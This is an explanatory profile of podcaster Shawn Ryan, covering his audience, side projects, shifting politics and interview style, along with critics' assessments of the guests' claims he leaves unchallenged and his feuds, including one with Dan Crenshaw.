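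He was in a strong position to ask for those terms. Daylight said its shows, including Jon Stewart's podcast, drew a combined total of more than 150 million views and downloads a month. Ryan's main YouTube channel gained about 143 million views in the month before the announcement, according to vidIQ's daily figures. vidIQ's estimates imply that YouTube advertising on those views was worth between $220,000 and $670,000. That range, which excludes sponsors, Patreon and merchandise, is wide because vidIQ is guessing at advertising rates.

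### Series beyond the interviews

Ryan presents the documentary series *Target Intelligence: PSYOP*, made by the production company Ironclad. It is about psychological operations, or PSYOPs, which are attempts to influence what people believe and how they behave. The notes to his podcast already advertised it for sale in October 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, it premiered as a ten-part audio series on 3 February 2026, with a new episode each week.

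The first episode traces the rise of Russia's troll farms, and Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, describes the influence campaigns she found while working in the company's counter-espionage team. The second is about "cognitive warfare", which is meant to change how people think as well as what they think. The journalist Bill Gertz and others argue that China is using TikTok to damage its users' thinking. Chase Hughes, a behaviour specialist whom Ryan had also interviewed on the podcast, explains an experiment in which people sit in a room filling with smoke. Later episodes cover intelligence agencies in Hollywood and directed-energy weapons. Each episode has several experts and a planned argument, whereas Ryan's podcast usually has a single guest and an open-ended conversation.

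Two days before Thanksgiving 2026, Standard Newswire's *Podcast Host Shawn Ryan Reveals Brand-New Bible Series Show Featuring Special Guests* (2026) announced Ryan's next project, a return to long conversations. The series would go through the whole Bible verse by verse, in episodes of up to eight hours. Ryan said he had hesitated but decided after praying that "this is what I need to be doing".

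The first guest, for the Thanksgiving Day episode on Genesis, was John Burke, a former pastor in Austin, Texas, who writes about near-death experiences. Burke had been on the podcast in April 2025 as one of the two authors discussing the Resurrection. Ryan expects the series to take about two years, which would mean finishing one of the Protestant Bible's 66 books roughly every eleven days.

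## What does Ryan stand for, and how do critics judge his interviews?

Ryan distrusts large institutions, above all the federal government and the companies that supply its wars. According to Mother Jones, he told Joe Rogan in September 2024, "I don't think we're the good guys anymore," and expressed regret about parts of his service. He complained of government lies and of the "military-industrial complex", the close ties between the armed forces, their suppliers and the politicians who approve the spending.

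He had explained the argument to Megyn Kelly a few months earlier, in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He began with the Iraq war, which he was glad to fight in at the time but now thinks the United States should have stayed out of. He found it "kind of weird" that Vice President Dick Cheney had once run Halliburton, the company that did the troops' laundry, supplied their fuel, built their barracks and cooked their food. He said Ukraine works in a similar way, because the United States sends missiles and tanks, then pays manufacturers to replace them, and the manufacturers give money to politicians.

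Cheney did run Halliburton until 2000, and its subsidiary KBR held the Army's main support contract in Iraq. These facts show who profited from the war, but not that they caused it, and Ryan tends to treat the two as the same. He does not oppose all wars. He told Kelly that the United States, to feed the arms industry, would probably provoke China into taking Taiwan, but a little later he said Taiwan was one place where America would probably need to step in.

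His choice of guests also fits poorly with this view. Erik Prince of Blackwater is a regular, and Ryan has given long, friendly interviews to founders of drone companies. He may see those companies as an alternative to the contractors he named to Kelly, such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but the start-ups also make money when the government buys weapons.

### "Not that far right"

In July 2025, Ryan described himself to Gavin Newsom as a moderate. He said people had painted him as "a MAGA troll" because of his guests, and added, "while I do lean conservative, I am not that far right."

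Some of his views fit that description. Before the 2024 election he told Kelly he could vote for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and he complained that conservatives throw a fit whenever anyone does something good for the planet. On cultural questions he is much further from the centre. He blamed the military's recruiting problems partly on compulsory vaccines and a "woke agenda", and in his interview with Pete Hegseth he accused Democrats of trying to make child abuse acceptable.

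He is also openly Christian. He told Kelly that in early 2023, after some especially dark interviews, he was close to giving up on the subjects he cared about. An old man at the gate of a resort in Sedona, Arizona, seemed to recite Ryan's thoughts back to him and told him these were no longer his fights. Ryan believes God was speaking to him and describes the experience as the start of his faith. He has since covered religion on the show alongside war and politics.

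Ryan's support for Donald Trump did not last. In September 2024 he told JD Vance, "Everybody is behind you guys, including me." By October 2025 he was saying that the administration had "botched" the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to *Podcast host Shawn Ryan on the Trump administration's handling of the Epstein files* (2025) from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. In January 2026 he said he regretted his vote, according to IBTimes UK's *Is Donald Trump Mentally Fit To Lead?* (2026). In June he called the administration "very self-serving" in a conversation with Kelly, according to The Daily Beast's *Ex-MAGA Pod Bro Eviscerates ‘Self-Serving’ Trump in Profane Tirade*.

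He was still critical of Trump in October, when the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked whether he had changed his opinion of him. "Oh yeah," Ryan said, adding that Trump had "totally gone against what he said he was going to do". Griffing (2026) reported the exchange in *MAGA Podcaster Nukes Trump’s Presidency*, a headline that still gave Ryan the "MAGA" label he had rejected in front of Newsom.

Ryan's break with Trump is consistent with what he said he wanted. He had told Kelly that a new president might end the war in Ukraine, and he said he voted to get the Epstein files released. In 2026 he complained that the wars had continued, that new ones had started, and that the government had fought to keep the files closed. Media Matters has reasons to pick clips that embarrass Trump, but Ryan made the same criticisms on other people's shows.

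### Letting guests talk

Ryan credits his interview method to a therapist who said very little. Ryan noticed that he worked things out by saying them aloud, and concluded that most people will keep talking if nobody stops them. His first interview lasted about two hours. As he gave guests more time, they told him more, and by 2024 his longest interview, with the former Marine special operator Cody Alford, had run nine hours.

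Ryan usually starts with the guest's childhood, a habit that began when an early guest unexpectedly described being abused. He guesses that three quarters of his guests were abused in some way as children. He asks them what advice they would give a child in the same position before moving on to the military, which he covers in as much detail as the guest will give.

He sees this as a correction to television. One of his examples is Tyler Vargas-Andrews, a Marine who lost an arm and a leg in the 2021 bombing at Kabul airport. Ryan told Kelly that *Good Morning America* had interviewed Vargas-Andrews for seven hours and shown five seconds. He was recalling what the Marine had told him, so the numbers may be off, but a morning programme has no room for such a story at full length. When YouTube objected to footage of the attack, Ryan removed it so that the interview could stay up, and put the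 uncut version behind a paywall.

Several guests say the interviews did them good. Ryan Hendrickson, the former Green Beret, spoke on the show about a sexual assault he suffered at age six. He told Mother Jones that the biggest benefit was hearing from people who had been through the same thing. Chris VanSant, a retired Delta Force team leader, said the episodes showed many people that "it's okay to talk about that stuff". Nick Lavery, a serving Green Beret, said such openness was unusual because special operations troops were supposed to behave like "cyborg robots", even in private.

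These accounts are sincere, but they come from guests willing to speak to a reporter about the show. Anyone who regretted an interview might have kept quiet, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on listeners. Still, Jonathan Jarry of McGill's Office for Science and Society, one of Ryan's harshest critics, agrees with the guests. He wrote that Ryan's long silences get men to open up, and that this is a kind of therapy many of them probably need, though it is "unregulated and unqualified."

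Praise also came from the other side of politics. Tommy Vietor, a former Obama spokesman who co-hosts *Pod Save America*, discussed the Newsom episode with the governor afterwards. In that episode, Ryan gave Newsom a gun, and Newsom talked about UFOs and his score of 960 on the SAT, the college admission test. Vietor said he didn't know Ryan's politics but respected his curiosity and his wish to connect with Newsom "as a human being". Vietor had no obvious reason to flatter Ryan, but his praise was for Ryan's manner and doesn't show whether Ryan tests what his guests say.

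The neuroscientist and podcaster Andrew Huberman defended that approach when he was a guest, asking how a host could get people to say what they really believe while constantly challenging them. His argument is good when a veteran is describing what he saw or felt, because he is often the best witness available. It works less well for claims about medicine or physics, which can be false however sincerely a guest believes them. A host can also ask how a guest knows something, or add a correction before release, without constantly challenging guests. Rogan occasionally has an assistant look something up during the recording, but Jarry found that Ryan does no fact-checking.

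A November 2024 interview with Blake Cook, a soldier who became a police officer, shows the method at its best and its worst. In the first half, Cook described how a friend's call had stopped him from taking his own life, which he had not yet told some of his relatives. In the second half, he explained how he had left the police. Supervisors had accused him of racial profiling and sent him for training, and he resigned after being accused of lying about an incident involving force. Cook's account was the one that mattered in the first story, but the second also involved supervisors and members of the public, and no one spoke for them.

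Ryan's sympathy for other veterans can lead him to defend them. He interviewed Eddie Gallagher, a SEAL whom a military jury had acquitted of murdering a prisoner in Iraq. Ryan told him he couldn't understand why people were so angry, even if Gallagher had stabbed the prisoner.

### The earphones and the lead paint

Jarry listened to five episodes and found false or misleading health claims that Ryan let pass. Huberman, for instance, worried about a yellow food dye because researchers had used it to make a mouse's skin transparent. Jarry explained that the dye reduces the scattering of light, an effect that could help doctors see inside the body but is not evidence that the dye is dangerous to eat. Gary Brecka, who sells health programmes, said the US government had waived safety trials for COVID-19 vaccines. The trials took place, but their stages overlapped to save time.

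Paul Saladino, who promotes a meat-based diet, told Ryan that people who wear AirPods are carrying "a small, low-powered microwave all day long". The comparison has some basis, since microwave ovens and Bluetooth earphones such as AirPods both use radio waves at around 2.4 gigahertz. But an oven puts about 1,000 watts into a closed metal box, while earphones typically emit about a hundredth of a watt or less, which is at least 100,000 times weaker. Unlike X-rays, waves at this frequency don't carry enough energy to break chemical bonds. The established way they harm the body is by heating it, and earphones are far too weak to heat it meaningfully.

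Ryan didn't ask how low "low-powered" was, a question that could have revealed the flaw. He said he was thinking of covering his bedroom in lead paint to keep signals out. Saladino advised against it, saying the paint would trap the Wi-Fi signal in the room, but didn't mention that lead paint can cause brain damage. He suggested switching devices off at night.

This exchange is a problem for Huberman's defence, which assumes a host who has doubts and holds them back to keep the guest talking. Ryan had none to hold back. In March 2026 he told another guest that he had just found out about microwaves and was throwing out his oven, according to Media Matters' *Podcaster Shawn Ryan calls out Trump administration for betrayal of MAHA movement* (2026). (MAHA, short for "Make America Healthy Again", is Kennedy's health campaign.)

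Jarry discusses only five of the roughly 200 episodes Ryan had released by then, those with Huberman, Brecka, Saladino, the consciousness writer Sean Webb and the UFO witness Michael Herrera. The sample is very small, and a critic looking for bad science would naturally start with these guests, so Jarry's finding can't show how often the show misleads people. His judgement that it contains as much medical misinformation as Rogan's is an impression, not based on a count. His examples do show that Ryan has no reliable way of catching guests' errors.

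### Questions for politicians

Ryan was just as gentle with politicians he agreed with. In August 2024, he asked Trump how he would win back people's trust in a government that was "not functioning right now", and whether anyone would be held accountable. In both questions, Ryan accepted Trump's case against the government and invited him to continue it.

Ryan can evidently disagree with a guest on a subject he knows from experience. When Hegseth argued against women in combat roles during their interview, Ryan told him, "I think women do have a place in combat." Ryan then suggested fixing the Defense Department by abandoning it, which seemed to surprise even Hegseth.

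That interview is also the best evidence for Huberman's argument, because Hegseth gave Ryan, a friendly interviewer, a plainer answer than he later gave a senator. He told Ryan he was "straight up saying that we should not have women in combat roles". When Senator Jeanne Shaheen read the remark back to him at his confirmation hearing, he said he had been talking about standards, not about the abilities of men and women.

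By 2026 Ryan had less faith in his method. In February he told a guest that he had interviewed about half of the administration and that "nothing they say they're going to do happens", as Media Matters' *Podcaster Shawn Ryan complains that Donald Trump hasn't lived up to his...* (2026) records. Days later the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna urged him to question Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche about the Epstein files for two hours. Ryan thought this would be useless because officials would lie, according to Media Matters' *Podcaster Shawn Ryan* (2026). This is close to his critics' view. The extra time that helps an honest guest explain himself can also help a guest who wants to mislead.

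### The Canadian sniper

In February 2023, Canada's special forces command sent Ryan a letter demanding that he take down an interview with Dallas Alexander, a former sniper in the elite Canadian unit Joint Task Force 2. The command said the episode contained classified footage of a record-breaking shot that killed an Islamic State fighter from about 3.5 kilometres away.

Alexander said he had consulted military colleagues before releasing the video. He and Ryan believed the real objection was to his criticism of the Canadian forces' COVID-19 vaccine mandate. Ryan cut anything that might be classified and reposted the interview.

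The command's stated reason seems more likely, since armed forces routinely protect film of special operations, even when the public already knows about the mission. But the two men had some reason to be suspicious, because the command had demanded the removal of the whole interview when cutting the footage would have met its stated concern.

### The Livelsberger email

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He killed himself and injured seven people. Mother Jones reports that he had been trying to publicise what he said he knew about UFOs and had offered Ryan an interview.

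Ryan announced that he was about to release something "mind boggling". Two days after the explosion he published an episode with Sam Shoemate, a retired Army officer, who read out an email Livelsberger had sent him. Livelsberger wrote that the United States and China had "gravitic propulsion systems", meaning aircraft that work by manipulating gravity. Ryan and Shoemate also speculated that Livelsberger had faked his death.

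Ryan said on the episode that they were "not necessarily validating" the email, and that he did not condone the attack. Releasing the message was defensible, since people wanted to know why a soldier had done this. The speculation is harder to defend, because it raised new questions about a death only two days old and the disclaimer about the email did not cover it. Mother Jones concluded that Ryan had "turned the tragedy into content" and given Livelsberger the audience he wanted. Lyle Jeremy Rubin, a former platoon commander in Afghanistan, told the magazine that war teaches soldiers to act on poor information, and that some keep doing so after they come home.

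### Dan Crenshaw

In late 2025 Ryan questioned the wealth of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from the Houston area and fellow former SEAL, and suggested that he had profited from insider trading. Crenshaw denied it. Ryan said his criticism wasn't personal and described it as a matter of public trust, according to PJ Media's *Shawn Ryan, Dan Crenshaw, and a Test of Nerve* (2026).

The quarrel grew when Ryan published a private message in which Crenshaw mentioned SEAL Team 6. Ryan said he took it as a threat. Crenshaw objected to that reading and threatened to sue, as described in OutKick's *Dan Crenshaw/Shawn Ryan Feud Explodes, Lawsuit Threat Faces Immediate Backlash*. He then challenged Ryan to have him on the show, and they agreed on 2 January 2026.

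Ryan cancelled the day before. In a video quoted in Mediaite's *‘You’ve Been Exposed’* (2026), he said Crenshaw had asked for "special concessions" and refused to sign a release form that even Trump had signed. Crenshaw answered about two hours later that his lawyer had accepted all the terms on the Monday. He said the only waiver they had tried to change covered rides in all-terrain vehicles, and that they had dropped the request. He also said Ryan had never sent him anything to sign. Crenshaw's statements are consistent only if the lawyers had exchanged a draft but no final form.

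Crenshaw published emails and travel receipts to support his account of who called off the interview. Ryan released nothing comparable, so Crenshaw's account is better supported. Crenshaw had already given his side of the wider quarrel on another podcast, Cleared Hot, in an episode recorded on 29 December, before he knew of the cancellation.

The allegation of insider trading remains unproven. Ryan said the interview would have been Crenshaw's chance to "prove to them that you are not insider trading", but Ryan had the burden of showing that a particular trade relied on confidential information. Crenshaw's campaign page, *The Truth About Dan Crenshaw* (Crenshaw for Congress), puts his largest ever stock portfolio at around $40,000. He told The Texas Tribune (2026) that he had made under $46,000 from shares in seven years and had not traded since March 2023. A small profit can still come from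 an illegal trade, but if Crenshaw's own figures are right, he did not get rich on the stock market while in Congress.

There is no sign that Crenshaw ever filed the lawsuit. Ryan faced another legal threat in February, when Kanakuk Ministries, a Christian camp in Missouri, demanded that he retract a statement about past child sex abuse there. He refused, according to *Shawn Ryan defies Kanakuk lawsuit threat over interview on child sex abuse* (Shepherd, 2026).

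In March 2026 Crenshaw lost his party's primary to Steve Toth, a state legislator, by 15 points. He blamed "the power of clickbait" and said voters had wrongly believed he was making millions from insider trading. Ryan had helped spread that suspicion, but The Texas Tribune names Toth and Tucker Carlson as those who pressed the charge and does not mention Ryan. Crenshaw had also quarreled with his party's right wing for years, Senator Ted Cruz had endorsed Toth, and a donor had given $675,000 to a group backing Toth.
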